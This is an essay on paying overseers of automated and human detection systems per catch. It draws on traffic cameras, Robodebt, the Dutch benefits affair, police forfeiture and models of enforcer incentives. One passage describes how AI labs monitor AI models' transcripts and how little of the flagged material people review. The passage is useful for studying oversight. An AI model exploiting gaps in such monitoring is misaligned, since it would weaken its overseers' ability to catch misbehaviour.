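# Paying the Overseers of Automated Detection From What It Catches

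## How an overseer comes to be paid from what a detector catches

In Brevard County, Florida, about 400 school buses carry AI-powered cameras that record cars driving past while the stop arm is out. The car's owner owes $225, and BusPatrol, the company that runs the cameras, earns $65 for each penalty collected plus $225 a month per camera. In the first school year, the sheriff's office mailed nearly 18,000 violation notices, according to News 6's *Brevard school bus cameras caught nearly 18K vehicles illegally passing* (2026).

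Paying people by what they catch is much older than AI. American prosecutors and tax collectors once earned their living that way, and some police forces, medical-bill auditors and hunters of software flaws still do in some form. Today a machine often does the catching, and the people who profit from its output may also be responsible for noticing when it is wrong. The money could make them worse at noticing errors, but it could also make them better at finding real violations by giving them a reason to search.

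### Detectors, flags and mistakes

A detector is any system, automated or human, that marks cases as suspected violations, faults or waste. Each case it marks is a flag. The overseer is whoever runs the detector, checks its flags or acts on them, and there can be more than one. In Brevard, BusPatrol runs the cameras, and the sheriff's office watches the footage and approves each notice. A BusPatrol spokesperson told News 6 that the sheriff's office gets back its actual personnel costs "to the penny" and no share of the fines. So BusPatrol gains from the flags it produces, but the office that decides on them does not.

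Many automated detectors give each case a score instead of a yes or no. Someone then has to pick a threshold, the score above which a case is flagged or a flag leads to action. A false positive is a flag on a case where nothing was wrong, and a false negative is a violation the detector missed. Lowering the threshold on the same detector means fewer false negatives but more false positives.

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 cases, 200 of which are violations. It catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other cases.

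| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Nothing wrong | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 flags, 490 are wrong, or 73%. The reason is the base rate, the share of all cases that are real violations. It is only 2% here, so a small error rate on the huge innocent group outweighs a high success rate on the tiny guilty one. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the general formula:

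share of flags that are right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − b) / b) × (1 / L))

In this formula, b is the base rate and L is the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the detector flags violations divided by the rate at which it flags non-violations. The detector in the table has an L of 90/5, or 18, so the formula gives 27% as the share of its flags that are right. For half its flags to be right at the same base rate, L would have to reach 49. If the detector still caught 90% of violations, it could then flag only about 1.8% of non-violations. With an L of 18 and a base rate of 10%, two thirds of its flags would be right.

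Pollanen gives likelihood ratios of roughly 2 to 6 for tools that predict which defendants will commit violence while awaiting trial. At a 2% base rate, that means between 4% and 11% of the flags are right. Rescaling the scores does not help, because it leaves the cases in the same order, and the limit on correct flags applies to human judgement as much as to software. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) points out that most flags can be false even when the false positive rate is tiny. If one person in 100,000 is a real target and the detector wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, there will be about a hundred false flags for each true one.

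How much the 73% matters depends on what happens to the flagged files. If a careful person reads all 670 and drops the 490 mistaken ones, the detector has cut the reading from 10,000 files to 670. If letters go out automatically, 490 people are accused of something they did not do. An overseer who earns a fixed sum for every flag gets 73% of that income from mistaken flags.

### How the money reaches the overseer

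Payment per catch means that the overseer's income rises with the number or value of flags. Parrillo's *The Banishment of the Profit Motive from American Government* (2014) describes this as an ordinary way to pay American officials in the 19th century. Prosecutors got a fee for every conviction, and tax collectors got a percentage of the evasion they uncovered. Legislators had a decent reason to pay officials this way, because earlier constables and assessors were mostly part-timers serving out of duty to their neighbours, and were reluctant to enforce liquor bans or new taxes that the neighbours hated. The payments produced a lot of enforcement, but they did not reduce resistance to the unpopular laws and quite possibly increased it. Parrillo argues that lawmakers switched to salaries so that officials would look disinterested and people would trust them more.

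The default since then has been a fixed budget. Fines go to the treasury, staff draw salaries, and no single flag raises anybody's income. Even so, Lemos and Minzner (2014), in *For-Profit Public Enforcement*, find that enforcers on fixed budgets are drawn towards big recoveries, because money is easy to count and boast about to a legislature. The Massachusetts attorney general, for example, reported more than $400 million in recoveries and savings on a budget of $37 million, and described this as a return of about ten to one. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that a salaried enforcer is also open to bribes, since the violator stands to lose far more from a case than the enforcer stands to gain. They proposed letting enforcers profit from enforcement. William Landes and Richard Posner replied that profit-seeking enforcers will enforce too much whenever the penalty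 exceeds the harm.

Retention is a rule that lets an agency keep the fines or property it takes. The agency's income rises with the total value it collects, and the money goes to its budget rather than to individuals. Lemos and Minzner found such rules common among American states, many of which let the attorney general's office keep a percentage of what it wins in antitrust cases. At the federal level, a health-care fraud account takes in criminal fines and forfeited assets and pays for further enforcement. Lemos and Minzner think retention is risky where over-enforcement is a danger, but that it may usefully motivate an agency that is doing far too little.

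A contractor more often works for a contingency fee, which is a share of the money it recovers or saves. A 2004 law let the IRS, the US tax agency, pay private collection firms up to 25% of the unpaid tax they brought in and keep up to another 25% for its own enforcement. Paying the firms this way was extremely controversial, but there was almost no protest about the IRS keeping a share, though this gave it a stake in the same collections.

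Pay per ticket, which Baltimore's speed-camera contractor also received, closely resembles the contingency fee. Contracts often combine it with a flat fee. Phoenix pays Verra Mobility $3,000 a month for each of 17 speed cameras, plus $20 for every ticket a driver pays, according to Phoenix New Times' *What to do if you get caught*. Washington, D.C., once used a block rate. In a contract that The Washington Times (2005) described, the vendor got $651,735 a month plus $23,000 for each 2,500 tickets above 53,750. The city had previously paid a flat $759,992, so the vendor earned more under the new contract only if it issued more than about 66,000 tickets a month. The Washington contract counted tickets issued, whereas Phoenix pays the bonus only on tickets that drivers pay, and this difference matters for errors.

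The company can take more from the fines than the government does. *The AI School Bus Camera Company Blanketing America in Tickets* (Duncan, 2026) describes how police in Montgomery County, Maryland, review BusPatrol's footage before a $250 ticket goes out. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, the county took about $18.5 million from these fines and the company took $40 million, according to Axios' *The latest in the automated traffic camera wars* (2026). A monthly service fee is still the more common arrangement in automated traffic enforcement (ATE), according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Seven Red Flags in ATE Contracts* (2024). The center objects to per-ticket fees mostly because the town that signs the contract has to absorb the fee or raise fines to cover it.

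A bounty is a reward for an outsider, paid for each accepted finding. What raises income is the number and size of the findings that the payer accepts, so the payer can refuse bad ones before any money moves. Software companies pay bounties for security flaws. American law has a version for fraud against the government, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the recovery. (Parrillo uses "bounty" more widely, for any payment that rewards an official for acting against people.)

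When the overseen party pays the overseer, the incentive is the reverse of payment per catch, and the error to expect is the false negative. An auditor whose client chooses and pays it keeps its income by keeping the client, and flagging problems does not help it do that. Parrillo describes a historical parallel in which clerks who collected a fee from each immigrant they naturalised approved people much faster and more willingly than the salaried examiners who replaced them.

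The last form is easy to miss because nobody keeps any money. A government writes expected savings into a budget, and an agency has to find them. The agency's income does not rise with each flag, but its managers must explain any shortfall. Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a A$1.2 billion savings measure in the 2015–16 budget, according to ANU's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*. Software estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging tax data, compared the estimate with their fortnightly records, and automatically raised a debt wherever the two differed. Someone who worked for half the year and lawfully drew benefits for the other half could appear to have cheated, because averaging spread the wages over both halves. The method was inaccurate and illegal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the assumptions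 behind any such savings estimate and give them to the finance department to test.

### What the pay can change

Under any of these arrangements, an overseer has to decide how many false positives to accept for each additional catch, how thoroughly to check the detector and the individual flags, and whether to remedy the harm from wrong flags, including for people who never complained. A formal model can relate all three decisions to the price of a flag, but they are easier to understand from a case.

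The Dutch childcare-benefit affair is a useful case, partly because the detector was to a large extent human. Officials investigated childminding agencies they suspected of organising fraud, then stopped benefits for whole groups of parents who used them. The tax administration had received €25 million a year to monitor benefits more closely, and the ministries that contributed wanted to recoup the money. *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives of the States General, 2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, contains evidence on each question.

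On tolerance, managers decided in February 2014 that officials could stop a benefit on "reasonable" doubt, rather than the "serious" doubt previously required. On checking, a senior manager described the people in these group cases as 80% bad and 20% good, and his superior accepted the approach. The manager later testified that the figures were assumptions with no particular evidence behind them. On correction, a new director had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks in December 2018 because the staff who should have handled them had spent the previous months on monitoring to meet the savings plan.

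Only the postponed objections can be traced directly to the money. The benefits director at the time attributed the lower threshold to heavy pressure on staff to tackle fraud after a widely reported scandal. The first extra staff under the savings plan did not start until that April. He also said that the plan's revenue came from regular work, such as rejecting applicants who did not live in the Netherlands. A former state secretary told the inquiry that the plan was fine if applied properly but a "perverse incentive" if officials treated it as a target. Political and financial pressure coincided here, so it is hard to say how much of the damage each caused.

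Correction is the hardest of the three to measure, and two figures tend to get mixed up. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed on appeal. In Brevard it was 24%, since 99 of the 414 vehicle owners who had hearings won. The share of all notices that were wrong may be lower than 24%, because people with a good case are more likely to contest. But more than 99 of the 18,000 notices may have been wrong, because plenty of people will pay $225 to be rid of the matter. The reversal rate is the share of wrong flags that somebody later finds and undoes, so calculating it requires knowing how many flags were wrong. If one Brevard notice in twenty were mistaken, there would be about 900 errors, and the hearings so far would have fixed roughly a ninth of them.

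Reversals can also come very late. Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept using income averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

### Watching people and watching AI

In all of these cases, the overseers watch people or firms, sometimes using AI as a tool. When they oversee AI itself, the detector looks for misbehaviour by a model, and a flag is typically a transcript of something the model did. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of the internal coding sessions run by AI agents were escalated for review. Other AI agents often do the initial review.

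Most of the measured evidence on payment per catch comes from the first kind of oversight, and only part of it carries over to monitoring AI models. In both, if serious misbehaviour is rare, most flags on it will probably be wrong unless the monitor is very selective. But many of the errors in the public cases came to light because a motorist could ask for a hearing or a parent could go to an ombudsman, and nobody appeals on behalf of a wrongly flagged transcript. A wrong flag on a transcript also does less harm, and the harm falls mainly on the reviewers who lose time to it. Those reviewers usually work for the company that built the model, so the closest funding form is often the fee from the overseen, where the worry is too few flags.

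## How payment per catch changes the threshold, the checking and the correction of errors

What an overseer earns from a flag and what a wrong flag costs it affect how sure it wants to be before flagging, how hard it checks and whether it undoes mistakes. A small model describes this relationship exactly. Its dollar amounts are invented, so how the results change with each amount matters more than the results themselves.

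### When a flag is worth making

Take one case that has a probability p of being a true violation. Handling a flag costs c in postage, staff time and hearings, whether or not the flag is right. A true catch brings society a benefit b, such as recovered money or a driver who stops next time. A false one does harm h to somebody who did nothing wrong. On average, a flag is worth

pb − (1 − p)h − c

and this is above zero when

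p > (h + c) / (b + h)

With b = $50, h = $350 and c = $10, the threshold is 360/400, or 0.9. It is high because a false accusation does seven times as much harm as a true catch does good. Someone who put that harm at only $50 would set the threshold at 0.6, so two people who disagree about how aggressive a detector should be may disagree only about h.

The detector screened 10,000 cases and flagged 670, of which only 180 were correct. That share, about 0.27, is far below 0.9. Acting on all the flags would bring $9,000 in benefit, cause $171,500 in harm and cost $6,700 to handle.

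Now suppose the overseer earns S for each flag and bears the handling cost c. If a flag is reversed, the overseer hands back S, which is the clawback, and pays a further penalty k. A wrong flag has a probability r of reversal, and a true flag always stands. The overseer's expected profit on a flag is

S − c − (1 − p) × r × (S + k)

so it flags when

p > 1 − (S − c) / (r(S + k))

Neither b nor h appears in this formula, so an overseer that cares only about its income will flag at the same level of suspicion whether a mistake costs the victim $5 or $5,000.

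Suppose S is $40 and clawback applies alone, so k is zero. The overseer's threshold is then 1 − 0.75/r. When r is 0.75 or less, the threshold is zero or below, so the overseer makes money by flagging everyone, including people it is almost sure are innocent. Each flag nets $30 after handling, and at a reversal rate of 0.1, a wrong flag costs the overseer an average of $4 in returned fees. On the 670 flags above, the overseer would clear $18,140 while society lost $169,200. Even if every error came to light, the threshold would rise only to 0.25, because a reversed flag would cost the overseer $10 in handling while a true one would still earn it $30.

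### Why finding errors matters more than taking back the fee

For the overseer's threshold to rise to society's 0.9, a wrong flag must cost the overseer $300 on average. At that threshold one flag in ten is wrong, so the $300 cancels the $30 the overseer nets on each of the ten. This requires a penalty of k = 300/r − 40.

| Reversal rate r | Threshold with clawback alone | Penalty k needed for a threshold of 0.9 | Number of flags whose profit one reversal wipes out |
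|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | flags everyone | $2,960 | 100 |
| 0.3 | flags everyone | $960 | 33 |
| 0.5 | flags everyone | $560 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | $335 | 12.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | $260 | 10 |

Once the penalty is in place, the rows are equivalent on paper but would work very differently in practice. When one reversal wipes out the profit on a hundred flags, a careful contractor can go bankrupt through bad luck, a careless one with few assets may never pay in full, and a public agency pays with taxpayers' money.

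A large penalty also makes it more profitable to hide errors. Suppose the overseer can cut r by five percentage points by writing vaguer notices or delaying action on objections. This saves it about $150 for every wrong flag if the penalty is $2,960, but less than $19 if the penalty is $335.

Suppose appeals wrongly overturn 2% of correct flags. In the top row, even a flag that is certain to be correct then carries an expected loss of $60, twice what it nets, so the overseer stops flagging altogether. At a reversal rate of 0.8, the same 2% raises the threshold only from 0.90 to 0.92. Rare, heavy penalties can therefore deter correct flags as well as wrong ones.

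So finding errors independently matters more than having a rule for taking back the fee. Medicare's recovery auditors return their fee when they lose on appeal, but the effect of any such rule depends on how many wrong flags reach an appeal. If one Brevard notice in twenty is mistaken, as guessed earlier, r there is about 0.11, close to the top row. Raising r substantially requires examining flags that nobody has contested. For example, an independent reviewer could repeat a random sample of decisions, or a payer could slip in seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers.

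Cutting the fee would also raise the threshold. At a reversal rate of 0.1 and with no penalty, a fee of $10.10 gives a threshold of about 0.9, a fee of $11 gives 0.09, and anything above about $11.11 leads the overseer to flag everyone again. Few payers know the cost of handling a flag precisely enough to set the fee this finely. A margin of ten cents over that cost also gives the overseer almost no reason to look for violations, so paying per catch would have little advantage over a salary.

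### Checking flags again and reopening old cases

After a flag has gone out, the overseer can pay m to look at it again. Let w be the share of flags that are wrong. If the check finds an error and the overseer withdraws the flag, it gives up S for certain, but it escapes the chance r of losing S + k. The check is worth

w(rk − (1 − r)S) − m

With w = 0.3, r = 0.1 and k = 0, the overseer loses $10.80 plus m on each check. It would lose money even if checking were free, because nine out of ten of the errors it finds would have stayed hidden and earned it $40 each.

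Clawback alone never makes checking profitable, even at a reversal rate of 1, because it can take back no more than the fee the overseer would give up by withdrawing the flag. A penalty, k, is also necessary, and it must be larger when the reversal rate, r, is lower. Ignoring the cost of the check, k has to exceed $360 when r is 0.1, but only $10 when r is 0.8. An overseer on a fixed budget earns no fee per flag, so a check costs it only m, and it loses no income by finding a mistake. It may still be too lazy or too busy to check.

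Under the penalties in the table, each of these checks would be worth $78 minus m to the overseer. If withdrawing a wrong flag in time prevents the whole $350 of harm, the same check is worth $105 minus m to society. The overseer would therefore skip worthwhile checks that cost between $78 and $105. Getting both the threshold and the checking right requires paying the overseer the full $50 that society gains from a catch and making a wrong flag cost it $400 on average, the sum of b and h. The overseer would then, in effect, take on all of society's gains and losses.

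Old cases are harder to correct because the deadline for appeal has passed, people have paid and moved on, and the chance that an error will surface by itself is close to zero. If r is zero, reopening a case costs the overseer $12 plus m on average. No penalty, however large, changes this, because the overseer never expects to pay it, so someone else has to be responsible for reopening old cases.

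If the penalty applies to errors the overseer reports itself, the value of a check becomes −w(1 − r)(S + k) − m. With a reversal rate of 0.1 and a penalty of $2,960, each check loses the overseer $810 plus m, so only an overseer with a strong motive other than money would check. With a reversal rate of 0.8 and a penalty of $335, the loss is $22.50 plus m. A payer that wants errors corrected should take back the fee on a self-reported mistake but waive the penalty.

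One faulty rule in an automated detector can produce thousands of wrong flags. Suppose an overseer earned $40 from each of 1,000 wrong flags caused by the same fault, and admitting one of them raises the reversal rate for the others from 0.1 to 0.8. Under clawback alone, that admission costs the overseer about $28,000 in fees. Robodebt's income averaging was a fault of this kind, since conceding it in one debt put every debt calculated the same way in doubt.

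### Where the model can fail

An overseer may be reluctant to accuse innocent people, out of personal dislike or because of professional norms. This reluctance acts like a personal loss, g, for each wrong flag. The overseer bears it whether or not anyone discovers the error, so a low reversal rate, r, does not reduce it. In the example, with a reversal rate of 0.1 and no penalty, a g of $296 alone would restore the threshold of 0.9. This may be why many officials with bad incentives behave decently. But g can only affect errors the overseer suspects, and payment per catch gives the overseer a reason not to look for them.

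Reputation is closer to k. A contractor that fears losing its next contract has more at stake than the fee, but only if the client learns about the errors and cares about them. A client that shares in the revenue may care less.

For an agency that keeps fines, S may also be smaller than the fine itself. If the legislature cuts the agency's ordinary budget by 75 cents for every dollar it keeps, a $40 fine adds only $10 to its income. That just covers the cost of handling it, so the agency no longer has a reason to over-flag.

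All of this assumes that p is accurate. A score of 0.9 is accurate only if about nine in ten cases with that score are violations. If only half are, an overseer that applies society's threshold will do $160 of net damage per flag. Finding out that the scores are wrong requires the same checking that loses the overseer money. The Dutch manager's figure of 80% bad was in effect an unchecked estimate of p.

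The model also assumes that the number of violations is fixed and that the overseer is given cases without having to find them. In reality, someone has to find the cases, and people commit fewer violations when they expect to be caught. Economists who debate paying enforcers have mostly argued about these two points.

### Paying enforcers to search

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed that private enforcers compete for violations. According to the summary in Landes and Posner's *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974), an enforcer who won a case would keep the entire fine, and one who lost would pay the defendant's legal expenses. The proposal therefore penalized failure, which many later schemes for paying by results do not.

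Letting the enforcer keep the whole fine is meant to prevent bribery. If a violator faces a $100 fine and the enforcer would earn $40 from it, any bribe between those amounts leaves both of them better off. *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* (Garoupa and Klerman, 2010) finds that a reward equal to the fine removes this incentive. If the reward is larger than the fine, enforcers can profit by paying people to break the law.

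Both problems occurred in England. For much of the early modern period, private informers prosecuted minor offences and typically received half the fine. The law forbade them to settle out of court, but the ban was largely unenforceable, and they were notorious for taking money to drop cases. A 1744 statute had the opposite problem. It paid ten shillings to anyone who handed a beggar over to a magistrate, while the beggar faced only a few days in a house of correction. Garoupa and Klerman quote a historian who found collusion "common everywhere", with beggars agreeing to commit vagrancy and splitting the reward.

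An early case of independent checking involved prosecutions that had been dropped. In the early 13th century, victims of crime could bring private prosecutions known as appeals, and about 40% of these ended in a settlement. Royal judges then began sending abandoned cases to a jury. Settlements became less common, since they no longer protected the accused. But the number of appeals also fell by more than half, because victims got no reward for winning and had lost the chance to be paid for settling. Closing off the corrupt income removed much of the reason to enforce, which is a fair point in favour of Becker and Stigler.

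Polinsky and Shavell (2001) conclude in *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* that rewards for reporting violations reduce bribery but encourage enforcers to frame innocent people, so the best reward may be fairly low.

### Too much enforcement or too little

Landes and Posner objected that letting enforcers keep the fines they collect encourages too much enforcement. Suppose a violation does $10 of harm. A government could catch every violator and fine each one $10. Catching 1% of them and fining each one $1,000 yields the same expected fine but costs much less, because it takes far fewer inspectors. Enforcers who keep the fines, however, earn $1,000 per catch and hire inspectors until adding more is no longer profitable, so the high fine that was meant to save on enforcement attracts more of it.

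Landes and Posner thought this explained why legislatures keep enforcement budgets small. The IRS had repeatedly told Congress that an extra dollar spent on enforcement would bring in much more than a dollar of tax, but Congress kept declining to spend it. A profit-seeking firm would have borrowed the money. In their view, the budget limit holds enforcement down to a more sensible level. They noted that their proof compares private enforcers with an ideal public agency, and that real agencies may be worse.

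Their discussion of discretion is also relevant to automated detectors. Laws nearly always forbid some conduct that legislators did not mean to forbid, so police and building inspectors overlook harmless breaches. An enforcer paid per fine has no reason to overlook a profitable breach. In the model, a harmless breach is a true violation with a b of zero. Society's threshold for it is above 1, so nobody should flag it even when the evidence is perfect, but the overseer still earns $40 for doing so.

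Landes and Posner saw no good reason to expect more abuse from private enforcers than from public ones, even though a private enforcer earns the same for convicting an innocent person as for convicting a guilty one. Money spent proving something true generally goes further than money spent proving something false, so framing an innocent person would usually be a bad investment. A private enforcer might also feel the cost of a failed prosecution more keenly. More prosecutions would mean more wrong convictions through honest mistakes, but they expected the best fine to be lower under private enforcement, so the total harm might be no greater.

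That argument depends heavily on a court that tests each accusation and an accused person with enough at stake to spend money on a defence, which in the model means a high r. This is reasonable for a criminal charge. But when an automated penalty is a couple of hundred dollars, contesting it takes a day's work and many people just pay, so the innocent person's advantage in court hardly matters. The enforcer also spends very little on each accusation, so the accusation no longer has to be a good investment by itself.

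Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, showed that enforcers paid from fines can also enforce too little. They have to cover their costs from the people they catch, and successful enforcement leaves few people to catch. In Polinsky's worked example, put in round numbers, everyone has $100, the most a fine can take. What people would gain from breaking the rule is spread evenly from nothing to $100, and a system that caught every violator would cost $25 per head of population.

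Competing enforcers who keep the fines expand until they break even, which happens when they catch 75% of violators. A monopoly enforcer stops at 37.5%, where its profit is highest. These rates stay the same however much harm a violation does, but the best rate for a public agency depends on the harm. If each violation does $70 of harm, the agency should catch 45% of violators, so competing enforcers catch too many. If each does $125 of harm, the agency should catch everyone, so competing enforcers catch too few. Fines could not fund that level of enforcement, because catching everyone would deter everyone and leave no fines to collect.

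Raising the reward does not fix this for a monopolist. In the same example, no bounty would get it to catch more than half of violators, because beyond that point a higher catch rate deters so many people that the number of catches falls. Competing enforcers would respond to a larger bounty, but once it exceeds the fine they have a reason to invent offences. A city that puts one company in charge of all its cameras creates something like Polinsky's monopolist, which earns the most when many drivers keep breaking the rule.

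A government that cares mainly about revenue is in much the same position. Garoupa and Klerman (2002), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with a Rent-Seeking Government*, find that, if offenders have enough money, such a government will enforce too aggressively against minor offences such as parking violations and too laxly against major crimes. This suggests that an agency funded by fines would tend to over-enforce against small, profitable violations and under-enforce against serious ones that bring in nothing, which is a more specific prediction than over-enforcement in general.

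Their later article gives a historical parallel. Elizabeth I and James I granted individuals the sole right to prosecute certain offences, which suited a monarch in need of revenue. One of these monopolists, Sir Stephen Proctor, provoked so many complaints that James had to imprison him in the Tower of London, and the House of Commons refused new taxes until the king revoked the monopoly.

### Paying for the part of the job that can be counted

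All of these theories treat enforcement as one activity that an enforcer does more or less of. But an overseer's job has at least two parts. It produces flags, which anyone can count, and it judges whether they are right, which is much harder to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when pay depends on only one part of such a job.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's running example is paying teachers for test results. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop what the tests leave out, such as curiosity and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

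Suppose a worker divides a limited amount of attention between a task the employer can measure and one it cannot, and finds an hour on either equally tiring. If the employer pays any commission on the measured task, the worker earns the most by spending every hour on it, so the unmeasured task gets no attention. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no commission. This holds even when the worker does not mind risk and responds strongly to money, and a strong response makes the problem worse.

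For an overseer, flagging is the measured task and careful checking is the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument would then favor a fixed salary, the opposite of what Becker and Stigler proposed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers on a flat wage willingly put in a certain amount of effort and divide it as the employer asks, while Becker and Stigler worried about enforcers who take bribes on top of a flat wage. Which assumption is closer to the truth probably varies by agency. The argument for a flat wage becomes much weaker if flags are nearly always right, or if somebody else can easily measure their accuracy.

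Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which sold through their own employees in some districts and through independent representatives in others. The best predictor of using employees was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) advised that it is typically best to avoid strong incentives and sometimes to avoid performance pay entirely. His example was the American bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

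Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that splitting the job can keep some of the benefit of performance pay. One worker takes the tasks that are easy to measure and gets strong incentives, and another takes the rest for something closer to a fixed wage. In automated detection, the company that finds possible violations can earn a fee per flag as long as somebody on a salary decides which flags stand. Brevard County's split between BusPatrol and the sheriff's office roughly follows this design. A fixed wage removes the reviewer's reason to approve bad flags, but it doesn't provide a reason to spend more than a few seconds on each flag.

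## Police departments that keep what they seize

An American police officer who thinks some cash or a car is connected to a crime can seize it, and in most states the officer's own department or its allies in the prosecutor's office keep much of the proceeds. Each seizure is a flag, usually based on the officer's suspicion rather than software. Brevard County separates earning from flags from deciding which ones stand, but police forfeiture has no such split. Economists have studied this way of keeping proceeds since the 1990s, so its effects on behaviour are better documented than those of most automated systems.

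### From a seizure to a police budget

In October 2020, police in Rochester, New York, raided the apartment of Cristal Starling, who ran a food cart, because they believed her boyfriend was dealing drugs. They found no drugs there, but they took her savings of $8,040 and passed the money to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration. Starling filed a claim, which forced the agency to go to court, but she did not realise she had to file a second one to get a hearing. A federal trial court gave the government the money by default, although her boyfriend had already been acquitted. The Rochester police stood to collect up to 80% of the money, according to the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm that represents Starling and campaigns against forfeiture. The Institute also published or helped to fund much of the research below.

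Starling lost her savings through civil forfeiture, in which the government brings a case against property instead of a person. An officer needs probable cause to seize the property, meaning reasonable grounds to connect it with a crime. The federal government and many states must then show that the connection is more likely than not before they can keep it. Nobody has to be convicted or even charged, whereas criminal forfeiture requires the government to convict the owner first. Owners in civil cases generally have no right to a free lawyer, and those who say somebody else committed the crime often have to prove their own innocence.

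"More likely than not" is a threshold of 0.5. Kelly (2021), an economist writing for the Institute, points out that the threshold can be lower in practice. When nobody contests a seizure in time, the property is forfeited by default, and the only standard anyone has applied is the officer's probable cause.

State law determines where the money goes. Kelly counts 44 states that give law enforcement a share, often all of it. North Carolina has no civil forfeiture and sends the proceeds of criminal forfeitures to its schools.

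Police in strict states can also use equitable sharing, which Congress created in 1984 to let local police hand a seizure to a federal agency and receive part of the proceeds. Some of these seizures come from joint investigations. In others, called "adoptions", local police make the seizure alone and a federal agency then takes it over, returning up to 80% of the proceeds. Federal law governs the forfeiture, including the standard of proof. Local agencies must spend the money on law enforcement, and the federal government will cut off any that spend it on something else, even if state law requires them to. North Carolina's agencies collect more than $11 million a year this way, according to *Testing Opposing Views of Forfeiture* (Kelly, 2019).

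Attorney General Eric Holder stopped almost all adoptions in 2015, and Jeff Sessions brought them back in 2017. Adoptions had always been the smaller part of the program, returning about $60 million to state and local agencies in 2014, while joint operations returned $413 million. Eleven states and the District of Columbia have passed laws to limit equitable sharing, according to the Institute for Justice's *Evaluating Efforts to Reform Equitable Sharing*. In January 2025, a Nevada trial court barred the state's police from using adoptions unless they comply fully with state law. Still, more than 5,000 agencies, about a third of those nationwide, were certified for the program in each year from 2019 to 2023, according to the institute's *A Large and Lucrative Program*.

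### When the county takes the money back

In the earlier model, cuts to an agency's ordinary budget could cancel out what it gained by keeping what it seized. In *Finders Keepers*, Baicker and Jacobson (2004) tested whether this happens. They compared county budgets with federal records of seizures in 48 states during the 1990s, and with records of seizures under state law in Arizona, California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania. In those five states, federal and state seizures together came to almost 7% of county police budgets.

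For each dollar that police seized through the federal program, counties cut their own police funding the next year by $1.55 in the national sample and by $1.31 in the five states. The margins of error are wide enough that both figures are consistent with counties taking back exactly a dollar. When Baicker and Jacobson allowed for a separate trend in each state, the estimates fell to about a dollar and were no longer statistically significant. For each dollar seized under state law, counties cut between 26 and 42 cents, but these estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Counties with bigger deficits took back more. Counties spent most of the money they took back on jails and courts, though in hard times they spent it on welfare.

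Police might instead be seizing more because they expect a budget cut. To check this, Baicker and Jacobson used mayoral elections, which tend to raise police spending for reasons unrelated to crime. An extra dollar of police budget reduced seizures by only about six cents. This effect is far too small to explain the federal result, but it could account for up to a quarter of the smaller result for state seizures.

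Police responded to how much they could actually keep. Where state law let them keep ten percentage points more of what they seized, they seized about 19 cents more per resident under state law, compared with an average of $1.14. The increase was about 28 cents in states whose counties did little offsetting. Drug arrests rose with retention only in those states, by roughly 17 per 100,000 residents for each ten points, or about 4% of the national average. The share of arrests for selling drugs fell and the share for possession rose. Baicker and Jacobson link this to a New York City tactic from the 1980s, when police set up roadblocks on the side of the highway where drivers were likely to be carrying cash to buy drugs, rather than the side where they were likely to be carrying drugs.

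The evidence on police behaviour is weaker than the evidence on budgets. Retention rules did not change within the five states during the study, so Baicker and Jacobson had to compare states that may differ in other ways. They also had to divide federal seizures among counties by population, because the government recorded them only for large judicial districts. Even so, the study gives reason not to infer an agency's incentive from the statute alone.

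### Deficits, arrests and race

*To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) examined 31 million arrests by 4,874 police departments in 36 states between 2002 and 2012. It tested whether a county's deficit has a different effect on arrests in states where police can keep at least half of what they seize. Simply comparing states that allow retention with states that do not would be misleading, because the two groups differ in population and much else. So would simply comparing counties with and without deficits, since a deficit may also mean fewer police.

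When there was a deficit and police could keep what they seized, arrests of Black and Hispanic people for drugs, drunk driving and prostitution were higher than they would otherwise have been, as were seizures of their property. For white people, the effect was clear only in prostitution arrests. Violent crime served as a comparison because it seldom produces anything to seize. Arrests for violent crime showed no effect for Black or white people and only a marginal one for Hispanic people.

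Makowsky and colleagues describe this as arrests increasing with deficits where police can keep the money, but their coefficients suggest something slightly different. The table below converts the coefficients into the change in arrests associated with a ten-percentage-point larger deficit, assuming the regressions measure the deficit as a fraction of local government spending.

| Arrests | States where police keep less than half | States where police keep half or more |
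|---|---|---|
| Black people, drugs | −12% | 0% |
| Hispanic people, drugs | −8% | +1% |
| White people, drugs | −1% | 0% |
| Black people, drunk driving | −15% | 0% |
| Hispanic people, drunk driving | −13% | 0% |
| White people, drunk driving | −7% | −1% |

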